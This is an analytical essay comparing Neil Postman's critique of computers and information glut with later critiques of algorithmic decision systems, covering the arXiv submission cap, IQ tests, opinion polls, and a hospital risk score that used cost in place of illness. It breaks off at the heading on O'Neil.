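# Neil Postman's critique of the computer age, compared with later critiques of algorithmic systems

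## Postman and the computers he wrote about

Neil Postman (1931–2003) was an American critic of media and education who taught at New York University (NYU) from 1959. He is best known for *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), which attacked television's effect on public life. Around 1990 he turned to computers. He argued that they give institutions an authority they have not earned, bury people in information nobody can use, and let officials deny responsibility for their decisions. Critics of risk scores, welfare algorithms and AI advice have since made claims that sound much like his, but they use different evidence and often propose different remedies. How close their claims are to his depends partly on what Postman meant by a computer, since the machines he had in mind were rather different from the ones his readers use now.

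### From English teacher to media critic

Postman took his doctorate in education at Teachers College, Columbia University, and began his career as an English teacher. As a graduate student in the 1950s he heard a lecture by Marshall McLuhan, then an obscure English professor from Toronto and later famous for the phrase "the medium is the message". In a 1995 interview, *Neil Postman on Marshall McLuhan*, Postman said he could not have written any of his books without McLuhan. He took from McLuhan the question of whether the form of a medium, regardless of its content, changes people's social relations, political ideas and habits of mind. He was much less attached to McLuhan's answers, some of which he thought irresponsible or wrong.

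McLuhan also suggested that Postman start a graduate programme on the question, and supplied the name, media ecology. Moran (2017), a co-founder, reports in *Foundations of media ecology* that New York State approved the doctorate in May 1971, that 23 students enrolled that autumn, and that 178 people had earned the degree by 2012. Postman defined media ecology as "the study of media as environments" in a 1970 essay, which the Media Ecology Association's *What Is Media Ecology?* reprints. By an environment he meant something that limits what people can see, say and do. A courtroom does this through explicit rules, and a television set also has rules, but people miss them because they take it for a mere machine. He liked to compare a medium to the contents of a Petri dish. In a passage that Strate (2004) quotes, he explains that a medium in biology is a substance in which a culture grows,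 and that media ecologists replace "substance" with "technology".

Some scholars in the field think Postman relied too heavily on the comparison with ecology. Stephens (2014), in *Toward a More Substantive Media Ecology*, objects that Postman's ecology is only a metaphor, in which language and culture form a world parallel to the physical one without fully connecting to it. The objection seems fair, and it also points to a limit in his critique of computers. Postman writes at length about how computers change the meaning of words such as "intelligence", but says very little about the electricity and metals they use or the waste they produce.

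Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death* grew out of his opening speech at the 1984 Frankfurt Book Fair. In the book, he complained that on television "all subject matter is presented as entertaining", as quoted in the German National Library's *Neil Postman*. Several of his books became bestsellers in Germany during the 1980s. His popularity there probably helps to explain why the German Informatics Society, a body of computer scientists, asked him to address its meeting in Stuttgart on 11 October 1990. IBM-Germany sponsored the event.

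In his speech *Informing Ourselves to Death*, Postman (1990) told his hosts that he knew little more about computers than the average person and had found the descriptions of their talks mysterious. He said he did know about what technologies undo. He added that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT was the only computer expert he had heard speak seriously about the disadvantages of computers. Long passages of the speech reappear, some almost word for word, in *Technopoly*, the book he published two years later.

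### The machines of 1990

The computers that worried Postman belonged to large organisations. In *Technopoly*, Postman (1992) writes that the computer had plainly increased the power of the armed forces, airlines, banks and tax-collecting agencies, and that researchers in physics and the other natural sciences could no longer do without it. Many of these computers were mainframes, large central machines that held an institution's records and that clerks used through terminals. The public saw the mainframes' output at the counter or in the post, as bills, refusals and junk mail.

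Small computers had reached homes and some classrooms by then, and Postman found them faintly comic. Their promoters said people could use them to balance a checkbook more neatly, keep track of recipes and draw up more logical shopping lists. He also collected newspaper reports of odder uses: software for designing giant water slides, courtroom graphics that helped jurors remember testimony, and an electronic Bible that could find any word in seconds. One report described a system that gave police the address of a caller in distress, and included a forecast that officers would one day know enough about each caller to judge how seriously to take the call. Postman mentions this system only in passing, though it is the item on his list closest to the systems that later critics write about.

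Networks hardly appear in *Technopoly* except as a source of trouble. In early November 1988 a self-copying program spread to some six thousand machines on ARPANET and connected networks, the forerunners of the internet. Postman was interested in how journalists reported it, with words such as infection, quarantine and vaccine, as if computers could fall ill. The World Wide Web opened to the public only in 1991 and had few users outside research when *Technopoly* appeared. When Clark, in *Home Alone with Technology*, asked him about the internet in the mid-1990s, Postman likened it to power steering or cruise control, a useful extra on a car that already existed. He said earlier inventions had already solved the problem of moving a lot of information to a lot of people quickly.

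In Salon's *Neil Postman* (2003), a former student recalls that Postman owned no computer, never used e-mail, and wrote some twenty books with a felt-tipped pen. His account of the technology is therefore second-hand, and he almost never describes how a particular program reached a particular result. He is better at observing what people say when a machine stands between them. He saw bank tellers telling customers that "the computers are down" as a sign of what he called the agentic shift, the passing of responsibility from a person to something more abstract. This observation does not depend on what sort of computer the bank owned, which is one reason to think parts of his critique could still apply to later computers.

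### Three stages and a premise

*Technopoly* sets the computer in a long history. Postman sorts cultures into three types by how much their beliefs control their tools or are controlled by them.

In what Postman calls a tool-using culture, beliefs govern how tools are used. His examples include the crossbow, which Pope Innocent II prohibited in the twelfth century as "hateful to God". Postman concedes that the ban covered only its use against Christians, but his point is that a religious authority claimed the right to say what a weapon was for. A tool-using culture may have many machines or few. Medieval Europe was full of windmills and clocks and still counts as one.

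In a technocracy, tools weaken traditional beliefs without destroying them. Richard Arkwright, a barber who built up the English factory system and controlled twenty factories by 1780, trained his workers, mostly children, to keep to the steady pace of the spinning machines. Factory work displaced custom and craft. Yet people in the nineteenth century still believed in sin, family, regional loyalty and the wisdom of their elders, and these beliefs coexisted uneasily with the new technological outlook.

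In a Technopoly the second outlook disappears. Postman's example begins in the autumn of 1910, when railroads in the northeastern United States asked a federal commission to let them raise freight rates. Louis Brandeis, who argued against the increase, brought engineers to testify that the companies could pay higher wages and still cut costs if they adopted "scientific management", the system of the engineer Frederick W. Taylor. Taylor's book followed in 1911. Postman finds the beliefs of Technopoly in it: efficiency is the chief goal of work and thought, technical calculation is better than human judgement, and what cannot be measured either does not exist or has no value. A technocracy also treats people as machinery at times, but as an unfortunate by-product, whereas Technopoly makes it a philosophy. When he wrote, Postman thought the United States was the only Technopoly.

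This chronology puts the start of Technopoly more than thirty years before the electronic computer, so the computer cannot have caused it. Postman calls the computer the "near-perfect machine" for a culture that already distrusted judgement, and he criticises that culture as much as the device. His evidence for the last stage is weaker than his prose suggests. The commission did rule against the railroads, but Postman notes that it did so mostly because they were already making enough money. He calls any starting date "an exercise in arbitrariness" and admits to liking 1910 partly for the pun on the fall of the year. His claim that Technopoly makes rival beliefs invisible is also hard to reconcile with the number of churches in the United States. He would reply that the old words survive with new meanings, which may be true but is hard to check. The stages work better as a way of asking who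 gives the orders in a particular office or school than as a history of the West.

The stages rest on Postman's premise that "embedded in every tool is an ideological bias", meaning that a tool inclines its users to see the world as one kind of thing and to value some skills over others. His favourite example is the mechanical clock. Benedictine monks wanted it so that they could keep their seven daily periods of prayer on time. By the middle of the fourteenth century it was also regulating the hours of workmen and merchants, and Postman, following the historian Lewis Mumford, holds that capitalism would have been impossible without it. The example shows that inventors are poor at predicting how their inventions will be used. It is weaker evidence that the clock itself has a bias, because the same device served prayer inside the monastery and trade outside it, and the difference was the institution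 around it.

Postman saw that it is harder to say which ideas belong to the computer than to the stethoscope, because a stethoscope has one job in one setting, whereas people put computers to almost any use and build them into other machines. He attributes to the computer the broad idea that "to a man with a computer, everything looks like data", and the belief that human beings are processors of information.

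### The five ideas of 1998

Postman, in *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, gave the shortest version of his views, in a lecture to a religious conference in Denver on 28 March 1998. The five are:

1. A culture pays a price for every technology, and the greater the technology, the greater the price.
2. The gains and losses fall on different people, and the winners try to persuade the losers that they have won too.
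3. Every technology carries a powerful idea, often a hidden one, about how to think and what to value.
4. A new technology changes the whole environment, as a drop of red dye colours all the water in a beaker.
5. People come to take a technology for part of nature, and then find it hard to imagine changing or controlling it.

Writers on AI cited Postman widely in 2025 and 2026. For instance, the blog post *Questions to evaluate technologies* (2026) turns each of these five ideas into questions to ask about AI.

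In his Denver lecture, Postman also softened his premise about bias. In 1992 he had held that the uses of a technology are "largely determined by the structure of the technology itself", and that once a culture lets it in, "it plays out its hand". He ended the lecture by saying that whether a technology does good or harm depends wholly on how alert people are to its effects. The two statements do not fit together well. On the earlier view, the decision that matters is whether to admit a technology at all, while the later view allows people to change course once it is in use. Rules, audits and rights of appeal make sense only if the later view is at least partly right.

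### Control over information, control over people

Postman uses the word "control" for two quite different things, and he does not always signal which he means.

One sense of control in Postman's writing is a society's control over information. Schools, courts, churches, political parties and families sort what reaches people by deciding what counts as knowledge, what is relevant to a case and what a child should learn first. His plainest example is a curriculum, which is meant to include some information and leave out the rest. When he writes that control has broken down, he usually means that such institutions can no longer do this sorting.

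Postman also writes about institutions' control over people. He says computers have made steelworkers, shopkeepers and dentists "more easily tracked and controlled", and he borrows the mathematician Norbert Wiener's description of computing as a technology of "command and control".

A computer can weaken the first kind of control and strengthen the second. Suppose a tax office stores every payment a citizen makes. It can then find and penalise that person more easily, but there may be far too many records for its staff, a court or a newspaper to interpret, so nobody is well placed to say what the records mean or which of them should count. If we use "control" in only one sense, Postman appears to complain in one chapter that there is too little of it and in another that there is too much. The complaints are compatible once we distinguish the two senses, but each needs its own evidence.

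### Automated decisions, old and new

Later critics mostly write about the second kind of control, particularly as exercised through automated decision systems, software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person. The term covers three kinds of program that work very differently.

A program with fixed rules applies conditions that somebody wrote in advance. A benefits office might run one that stops a payment whenever a claimant's recorded income passes a legal limit. The rule may be harsh or the record wrong, but an official can explain the result by pointing to the line of code that produced it.

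A statistical score estimates something about a person from what happened to other people. A lender, for example, uses thousands of past loans to measure how strongly income, debts and missed payments were associated with default, then uses those associations to score a new applicant. The lender still has to choose a cut-off, which is a policy decision even when the score looks like a fact. A refusal based on a score is harder to explain because it depends partly on how other borrowers behaved.

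A language model is a program that its developers train on very large amounts of text until it can continue a passage plausibly. It can then follow written instructions. An employer might give one a pile of job applications and ask which candidates to interview. Nobody wrote the rule it follows in choosing them. It can produce fluent reasons for its choice, but those may not be what led to it, and rewording an application may change its answer.

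Real systems often combine the three, as when a score feeds a fixed rule that sends every case above a threshold to an investigator.

Postman's 1990 complaints fit the first two best. The bank, tax office and airline in his examples ran on rules and records, and people who were "subjected to more examinations" and reduced to "numerical objects" were being given something like scores. He knew of nothing like the third. The nearest example in *Technopoly* is ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation of a therapist, which used a few simple rules to turn typed statements into questions and still persuaded some users that it was more than a machine.

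## How more information can mean less control

Postman's complaint that schools, courts and families can no longer sort information rests on a short argument in the fifth chapter of *Technopoly*. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. A technology increases the supply of information.
2. The larger supply strains the institutions that sort it.
3. People add new controls to cope.
4. Where the new controls are themselves technical, they produce more information, which adds to the strain.

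Postman thinks the supply of information eventually grows beyond anyone's control, and people then struggle to find meaning in their experience or imagine a reasonable future. He calls this condition information glut, a supply too large for institutions to sort, weigh or use.

Every control produces some new information, and the amount determines whether the loop grows without end. Suppose an office handles 100 documents, and handling them creates 40 further records, such as logs, queries and summaries. Handling those creates another 16, and so on. The total settles at about 167, which a somewhat larger office can handle. If every 100 documents create 100 or more new records, the total grows without end, however many people the office hires. Postman writes as if technical controls generally led to endless growth, but he gives no figures that would show which case applies.

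Postman's own history includes a technical control that worked, the index. Within fifty years of Gutenberg's press, printers had produced more than eight million books. They then began to number the pages, which made accurate indexes possible. An index makes a book longer, but it saves far more reading than it adds. England also went from 34 schools in 1480 to 444 by 1660, partly, in Postman's view, because somebody had to choose among all the books. For the next two centuries, he says, no invention much changed the amount or speed of information, and institutions caught up. The telegraph ended this pause in the 1840s, and photography, broadcasting and computers followed. On this account, the pace of change matters at least as much as the volume of information.

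To show how large the information glut had become in the United States, Postman lists 260,000 billboards, 11,520 newspapers, 40,000 new book titles a year and more than 60 billion pieces of junk mail. These figures measure the supply of information, but they don't show that courts or schools had become worse at their jobs.

### What a court leaves out

Postman compares institutions to an immune system, which destroys unwanted cells. His best example is a trial, where the rules of evidence limit what the jury hears because thousands of events may bear on even a simple dispute.

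In a burglary trial, a neighbour might offer to testify that her sister saw the defendant climb out of the window. The judge will normally keep this from the jury as hearsay, because the lawyers cannot question the sister. The prosecutor might also want to mention the defendant's old burglary conviction. The judge will usually refuse, since the jury might punish him for the earlier crime. If the lawyers argue about either point, they do so out of the jury's hearing. American law has many exceptions (a defendant who testifies may have to answer questions about some past convictions), but each has a stated reason.

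A court may exclude a defendant's old conviction even though the conviction is real and might make guilt more likely. It does so because of a theory of justice in which people should answer for the act they are charged with. Anyone who asks why the fact is missing can get an explanation based on the purpose of a trial.

A school also limits information through its curriculum. Postman's university offered no courses in astrology, dianetics or creationism, although there was plenty of information about all three. Parents once limited information by avoiding certain words and subjects in front of children. Postman says it is obvious to everyone that families can no longer do this, but he offers no evidence.

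The immune system is a flawed model because it protects errors too. Postman grew up in a household of Democrats who treated anything a Republican said as rubbish. He tells this as a joke but also counts it as an example of information control that worked. He describes the trial of Galileo as a dispute about which information was admissible, in which Cardinal Bellarmine defended the Bible's authority to decide. Bellarmine was wrong about the motion of the earth. Postman accepts that all such theories oversimplify and says he is not arguing for fundamentalism, but he gives no way of telling harmful information from an unwelcome truth. Courts at least allow appeals, which families and political parties mostly lack.

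### Bureaucrats, experts and their instruments

As these institutions weaken, Postman argues, Technopoly turns to technical substitutes. He names three: bureaucracy, expertise and technical machinery.

A bureaucracy cuts information down by standardising it. A printed form leaves out any detail it has no box for, and Postman grants that some problems need this. His example is the decision in 1884 to divide the world into twenty-four time zones. Before that, towns a mile or two apart could keep different times, which made railways hard to run. He objects that officials now apply bureaucracy to moral and social questions, although its only theory is that efficiency comes first. His extreme case is Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Bureaucracy also adds to the information that has to be controlled, because its techniques need staff, the staff produce paperwork,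 and managers set up further offices to coordinate existing ones.

I doubt that the contrast with courts is as clean as Postman makes it. A clerk in a benefits office applies a statute that legislators passed after arguing about who deserves help, so the form indirectly reflects a moral theory. Courts have forms and filing deadlines too. The important difference seems to be whether anybody on the spot may appeal to the purpose of the rules when the procedure gives a bad result.

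Experts reduce information by reading what nobody else has time to read and discarding most of it. Postman thinks this works for rockets and sewers, less well for medicine and architecture, and disastrously for education, law and family life. He assumes readers will agree that there are no experts in child-rearing. But in 1992, the year his book appeared, the American Academy of Pediatrics began advising parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and cot deaths in the United States fell by about half over the following decade. Babies had been dying because parents lacked a piece of technical information. His point holds better for questions such as what a child should grow up to care about.

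Postman uses "technical machinery" to mean instruments such as tests, standard forms and opinion polls, which turn a broad idea into a number that an institution can act on.

### What Postman took from Beniger

Much of this comes from the American sociologist James Beniger, whose book Postman ranks among the three or four most important on information and culture. *The Control Revolution* (Beniger, 1986) traces the information society to the nineteenth century, when steam power moved goods faster than people could keep track of them. For example, most early railroads had a single track and trains reached thirty miles an hour, so head-on collisions were a constant danger. Some lines ran every train in one direction one day and in the other direction the next. This required hardly any information but was useless on a busy route. The Western Railroad instead gave its conductors timetables, synchronised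 watches and detailed instructions for delays and breakdowns. Beniger suggests that these conductors were possibly the first people an organisation used as programmable decision makers.

Controls of this kind produced more information. According to *The Twilight of Sovereignty*, a book on the information revolution, railroad managers had to file standardised daily, weekly and monthly reports on traffic, maintenance and costs. The reports shifted power up the hierarchy to the people who received them.

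Postman took the examples of the standard form and time zones from Beniger, along with the view that bureaucracy is the most important technical answer to a crisis of control. He also adopted Beniger's idea that organisations control things by destroying information. Beniger had defined rationalisation as "the destruction or ignoring of information in order to facilitate its processing".

Postman did not adopt Beniger's conclusion that a society's ability to maintain control grows in proportion to its information technologies. Beniger describes faster machines and better controls as driving each other upwards in a "positive spiral". Postman describes much the same loop, but in Beniger's account the controls work, and trains, for example, stop colliding. They disagree partly because Beniger uses "control" to mean influence towards a goal that somebody has already set, whereas Postman is worried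 about how a society decides which goals and facts matter. A railroad that knew the position of every wagon would have more control in Beniger's sense, but that information would not help a town decide whether it wanted a railroad.

On his own terms, Beniger has better evidence than Postman. Cosma Shalizi points out in a review of *The Control Revolution* that by the end of the First World War, the techniques it describes were good enough for governments to run whole economies by central planning. Shalizi also notes that the book is almost entirely about the United States and has little on computerisation. One of Beniger's findings could support Postman. Beniger and Nass (1984) used US census data to show a steady rise in the share of workers engaged in "preprocessing", the selecting and structuring of information before anyone uses it, relative to other kinds of information work. This would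 happen if sorting were becoming a burden, but also if it paid well.

### War, famine and the price of fish

Postman thought more information was the wrong remedy because he believed our worst problems do not come from a shortage of it. In his Stuttgart speech, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, he asked whether a lack of information had caused the invasion or made children starve in Ethiopia. He asked the same about divorce, misbehaving children and mental breakdown, and concluded that the cause of most misery "has nothing to do with the sort of information made accessible by computers". In *Technopoly* he made the weaker claim that "very few" such problems arise from insufficient information, and conceded that cultures can suffer grievously from a lack of it.

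The war example is less clear than it looks. A government that invades a neighbour because it misjudges how other states will respond lacks information, though a database could hardly supply it.

Famine is a harder case for Postman. The economist Amartya Sen argued that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". The chapter *Democracies and Famines* (2016) gives his reasons: a free press can alert citizens and governments to hunger, opposition politicians can attack a government that does nothing, and voters can remove it. He contrasts this with China, where famine killed close to 30 million people between 1958 and 1961. According to an account of Sen's work in the Indian news site ThePrint, the Chinese government kept its disastrous policies for three years because no free press, opposition party or critical parliament put pressure on it. Local officials made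 things worse by falsely reporting miraculous grain yields, and some economists think the central government was largely unaware of how far the famine had spread.

Critics have disputed Sen's claim. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, points to the famine of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar, when India already had elections and a free press. Massing (2003), in *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, described how about 350 million people in India went to bed hungry while the government held a surplus of more than 50 million tons of grain. People knew this without computers, so Postman seems right here. News of hunger helps when somebody in power stands to lose by ignoring it, and sudden famine embarrasses a government more than chronic malnutrition does.

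The clearest counterexample is *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007), a study of what happened to sardine fishing when mobile phones reached the coast of Kerala, in southern India, between 1997 and 2001. Before then, a fisherman at sea could not know which beach had buyers, and his catch would soon spoil. On 14 January 1997, for example, eleven fishermen at Badagara beach threw away their catches although 27 buyers were waiting at markets within 15 kilometres, according to *How the Mobile Phone brought down the price of Fish* (2007), a blog post that quotes a summary in *The Economist*.

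Jensen surveyed fifteen beach markets. Phone service reached different stretches of the coast at different dates, so he could compare places with phones to places still without them. Once phones arrived, the spread of prices between markets (the standard deviation as a share of the average price) fell from 60–70 per cent to 15 per cent or less. Waste, previously 5–8 per cent of the catch, disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8 per cent and consumer prices fell by about 4 per cent. Some researchers who later studied the same trade doubt that fishermen phone round for prices and then sail to the best market, so the mechanism is less certain than the fall in price differences.

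A fisherman with a boatload of sardines has one decision to make, a few hours to make it and the means to act on the answer. Many practical problems are like this, so Postman's "very few" is too strong. I think he is more convincing where the people who could act already know what is wrong, as in India in 2003. He may well be right about the personal troubles he mentions, such as divorce, although he relies only on the reader's agreement.

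### The chocolate éclair study

Postman also claimed that information glut makes people credulous, and he supported this with what he called an experiment. He would tell a colleague who had not yet read the morning's *New York Times* about a fascinating article he had made up. In one version, researchers had found that the best way to lose weight was a normal diet plus chocolate éclairs, thanks to a nutrient called "encomial dioxin". In another, neurophysiologists had linked jogging to reduced intelligence. He reported that about two-thirds of the people he tried this on believed him, or at least did not wholly disbelieve him. He explained this by comparison with a pack of cards. Someone turning over a new pack expects the ten of spades after the nine, but in a shuffled pack no card is a surprise. He thought modern people have no settled picture of the world that would make a claim look absurd.

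Postman changed the details of these made-up studies between tellings. In the 1990 speech, he attributed the éclair study to Harvard and said it involved six éclairs a day. In the book, he attributed it to the University of Minnesota and said three. When he spoke in Stuttgart, he attributed the jogging study to the University of Stuttgart. Such changes are harmless in a joke, but they give little reason to trust his two-thirds figure. He also does not say how many people he tried it on, and those who replied "Really? Is that possible?" may only have been polite to a colleague.

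The larger problem is that Postman had no comparison group. He could have told some colleagues about the éclairs without mentioning a university, or told others about a real study with surprising results. To support his explanation, he would also need to try the prank on people with a settled picture of the world. He says elsewhere in the book that strict believers are sealed off from unwanted information, so if he is right they should be harder to fool, but he never tested them. Without such comparisons, the prank is equally good evidence that people trust their colleagues about what is in the newspaper, which is usually sensible.

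Psychologists had already run controlled studies of belief in false statements. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had college students rate how sure they were that 60 plausible statements were true or false, on three occasions two weeks apart. Some statements came back each time, and the others were new. The students grew more confident in the repeated statements, including the false ones, but not in the new ones, so the difference can be attributed to repetition. The study does not test Postman's idea about world-views, but it suggests another way a flood of information could mislead people, since a false claim that circulates widely will reach the same person several times.

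### Filters that choose for each reader

Later writers on overload share Postman's diagnosis more than his pessimism about technical solutions. The computer scientist Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, describes a state in which individuals, institutions and governments lose the capacity for sound decisions because AI-driven systems demand too much of their attention. He thinks AI could also relieve the problem by filtering and summarising information, provided that its designers put the resilience of society ahead of profit. He would require developers of high-risk systems to document them and submit to independent audits. Postman would probably have doubted that people could keep up with the audits, and Lahlou himself accepts that human oversight of algorithms fails when the overseers lack the capacity to check them. His paper reviews other people's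 findings and does not measure overload, so it cannot show whether filters relieve more overload than they cause.

Postman complained in 1990 that information came "directed at no one in particular", which was a fair description of billboards and junk mail. Social media feeds are different because they select from an enormous supply for each reader, and they reduce volume extremely well. But a company sets the standard of relevance, often according to what will keep the reader on the site, and the reader cannot ask why an item is missing in the way a lawyer can ask a judge. Postman's demand that the sorting follow from a purpose people can examine and dispute therefore applies to feeds much better than his complaint that nobody sorts information any more.

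### The arXiv cap

In October 2026 arXiv, which was struggling with the number of papers it received, responded in a way Postman would have recognised. arXiv is an online repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check submissions. Boboris (2026) announced the change on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. She wrote that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people well above it, but that this limit had gone. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

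arXiv's September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. This is a rare measurement of the quantity that Postman left out, and it is well short of the runaway case. But the tickets are only part of the extra work. CERN Courier reports that the number of papers held back because a quality-assurance tool or a moderator flagged them has risen faster than the number of rejections, and quotes arXiv's Sigurðsson on the "major strain" this causes. Automatic flagging that makes more work for volunteers is what Postman's loop predicts. Even so, most of arXiv's trouble seems to come from the doubling of submissions, and rather little from its own controls.

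arXiv had already tried several remedies. Gault (2026) reports that it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science late in 2025, began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one in January, and in May announced one-year bans for people who submitted AI slop. From 1 October each submitter may send two papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at once.

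A cap is cruder than a rule of evidence, because a judge excludes hearsay for what it is, while arXiv now turns away a third paper without looking at it. But counting papers takes little work and produces almost no new information to sort. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time the moderators have instead of how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the cap. Her objection is a good argument against a permanent cap, since a researcher who works quickly with AI may have three good papers in a month. The case for the cap is that moderators' time already limited how many papers arXiv could process. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending in large numbers of poor papers, and that good papers could wait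 days or weeks as a result.

The cap has not reduced the total so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions for October, about 4 per cent more than in September. The average rise over the previous two years was a little under 3 per cent a month. The day after the announcement, the blogger telescoper (2026) also noticed a gap in the rule. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors in a large group can take turns. One month is too little to judge by, and the total may be the wrong measure, since a cap on the most prolific submitters could shorten the queue for everyone else even while the number of papers kept rising. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap, partly to give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools. If the new tools flag more papers than the volunteers can read, arXiv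 will need another limit.

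## From intelligence tests to risk scores

In *Technopoly*, Postman devoted a chapter, "Invisible Technologies", to the instruments that turn a broad idea into a number. An invisible technology is a technique that works like a machine, although hardly anyone thinks of it as one. His examples include the number zero, credit cards, accounting procedures, the grading of students and the university course. He had taught about two hundred courses and did not know why each one lasted exactly fifteen weeks, or why each meeting ran for an hour and fifty minutes. If the reason was administrative convenience, he thought, the course was a fraud, because universities present it as a structure for learning when it is really a way of allocating rooms and keeping records.

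On this account, such techniques do harm mainly because people forget where they came from and so cannot imagine replacing them. The form of a technique also affects its results. Someone who knows only roughly when Thomas Jefferson lived will do better on a question about the date of his death if it offers four dates to choose from, but the mark does not show that the format helped.

### Intelligence as a thing

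Postman's main example is the intelligence test, and he takes his argument from *The Mismeasure of Man*, by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. The argument has three steps: people treat intelligence as a thing (reification), they rank one another by it, and the score hides the choices that produced it.

Reification means treating an abstract idea as a thing. People use the word "intelligence" for a range of abilities they approve of, such as choosing the right word or seeing through a bad argument. If they start to think of it as an organ like the liver, they will expect a scientific procedure to find and measure it.

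Ranking people requires a single scale. Someone who is good with words and poor at geometry ranks neither above nor below someone with the opposite strengths until a tester decides how much each ability counts. The tester can then add up the marks and put everyone in order.

Gould wrote that "the mystique of science proclaims that numbers are the ultimate test of objectivity", and Postman concludes that people remember the number and forget that the tester chose what to count. His comic example is Lewis Terman, who promoted IQ tests in America and estimated the IQs of historical figures. Terman put Francis Galton, the Victorian founder of eugenics, above 200, Charles Darwin at 135 and Copernicus between 100 and 110, which would make Galton about twice as intelligent as Copernicus.

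Postman is more worried about comparisons between races. He asks what a teacher or employer could do with the finding that one group has a higher average score than another, since they can learn nothing from it about a particular person. He thinks people want such findings because they give a prejudice the authority of science, which people can use when deciding who gets resources.

The argument against reification is strong, but it does not show that the tests are useless. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association put the correlation between IQ scores and school grades at about 0.5, so the scores account for roughly a quarter of the variation in grades. A score can predict grades without measuring a thing in the head, just as an address can predict income. Postman quotes the psychologist E. L. Thorndike's admission that nobody knew what the tests measured, and he seems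 to think this is enough to decide the question. But whether a school should act on a score also depends on how well it predicts and what happens to the children for whom the prediction is wrong. Later critics ask these questions about risk scores.

### Opinion polls

Postman once attended a two-day meeting at which US congressmen discussed the country's future with ten consultants, eight of them pollsters. The pollsters reported, for example, that the public had lost interest in the women's movement. He saw the congressmen give less and less attention to their own ideas, and none of them asked how the pollsters had worded their questions.

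Polling reifies opinion by treating it as an object inside a person, which the right question will extract. Postman thinks an opinion is closer to a process, in which people learn, argue and change their minds. He also complains that pollsters seldom report what people know about a subject. In a poll he made up, 72 per cent of Americans wanted to withdraw economic aid from Nicaragua, and 28 per cent of that group thought Nicaragua was in central Asia. Ranking matters less in polls than in intelligence tests, but television ratings do rank programmes, and a "good" programme has come to mean one with a large audience.

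The evidence on wording supports Postman, and much of it comes from survey researchers. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62 per cent of Americans said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said it should forbid them. Many polling firms now publish their questions, so anyone can check the wording behind a number. The congressmen did not check it, which is a slightly different fault from the one Postman describes.

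### How designers build a risk score

A risk score repeats Gould's steps. Suppose a court wants to know which defendants are dangerous. No record says so directly, and the designers have to pick something that the records do contain, such as whether police arrested a person again within two years. Rearrest is then their proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they want to know. (Reducing people to what an office can record is also the start of what James C. Scott calls legibility.)

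The developers then fit a model to past cases, as a lender does with old loans, and the model gives every new defendant a single number that ranks them against the others. Somebody then sets a threshold and calls everyone above it "high risk". A judge who reads that label does not see that people chose rearrest as the outcome to predict and chose where to set the threshold.

The word "risk" can be misleading. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, quotes Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges. He warned that a man who had molested a small child every day for a year could be rated low risk because he probably had a job, while a drunk would look high risk because he was homeless.

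A risk score is in one respect easier to criticise than an IQ score. It predicts an event that will either happen or not, so anyone with the records can count the mistakes and see who suffers from them.

### Cost in place of illness

The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from American hospitals. Many of them run programmes that give very sick patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product using its inputs, predictions and stated target, which outsiders can rarely obtain. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors,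 who considered whether to enrol them.

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much patients would cost in the following year. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. The scores were a much worse guide to illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8.

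The two results are consistent because American medicine spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, by about $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, which can keep even insured people from seeing a doctor, and Black patients' distrust of the health system. The software did not use race. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those automatically selected would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

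To see how much the proxy mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. When the target was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group were Black. When it was avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays, the figure was 21.0 per cent, and when it was chronic illness it was 26.7 per cent. All three targets are reasonable, but predicting chronic illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the number of Black patients in line for help.

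The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients of its own. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers began working with the company, without pay, to build the change into a future version.

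Nearly everything here fits Postman's account. Somebody replaced "need" with a number, cost, and the choice was so convenient that it became standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used programs, it judged them by how well they predicted costs, so its check could not have caught the mistake. The repair fits his account less well, because it replaced the number with a better one. The new number still has some of the same weakness, since a patient usually has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. But in his chapter Postman does not consider replacing a bad measure with a less bad one, which in this case would have helped a lot of sick people.

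### O'Neil's three marks

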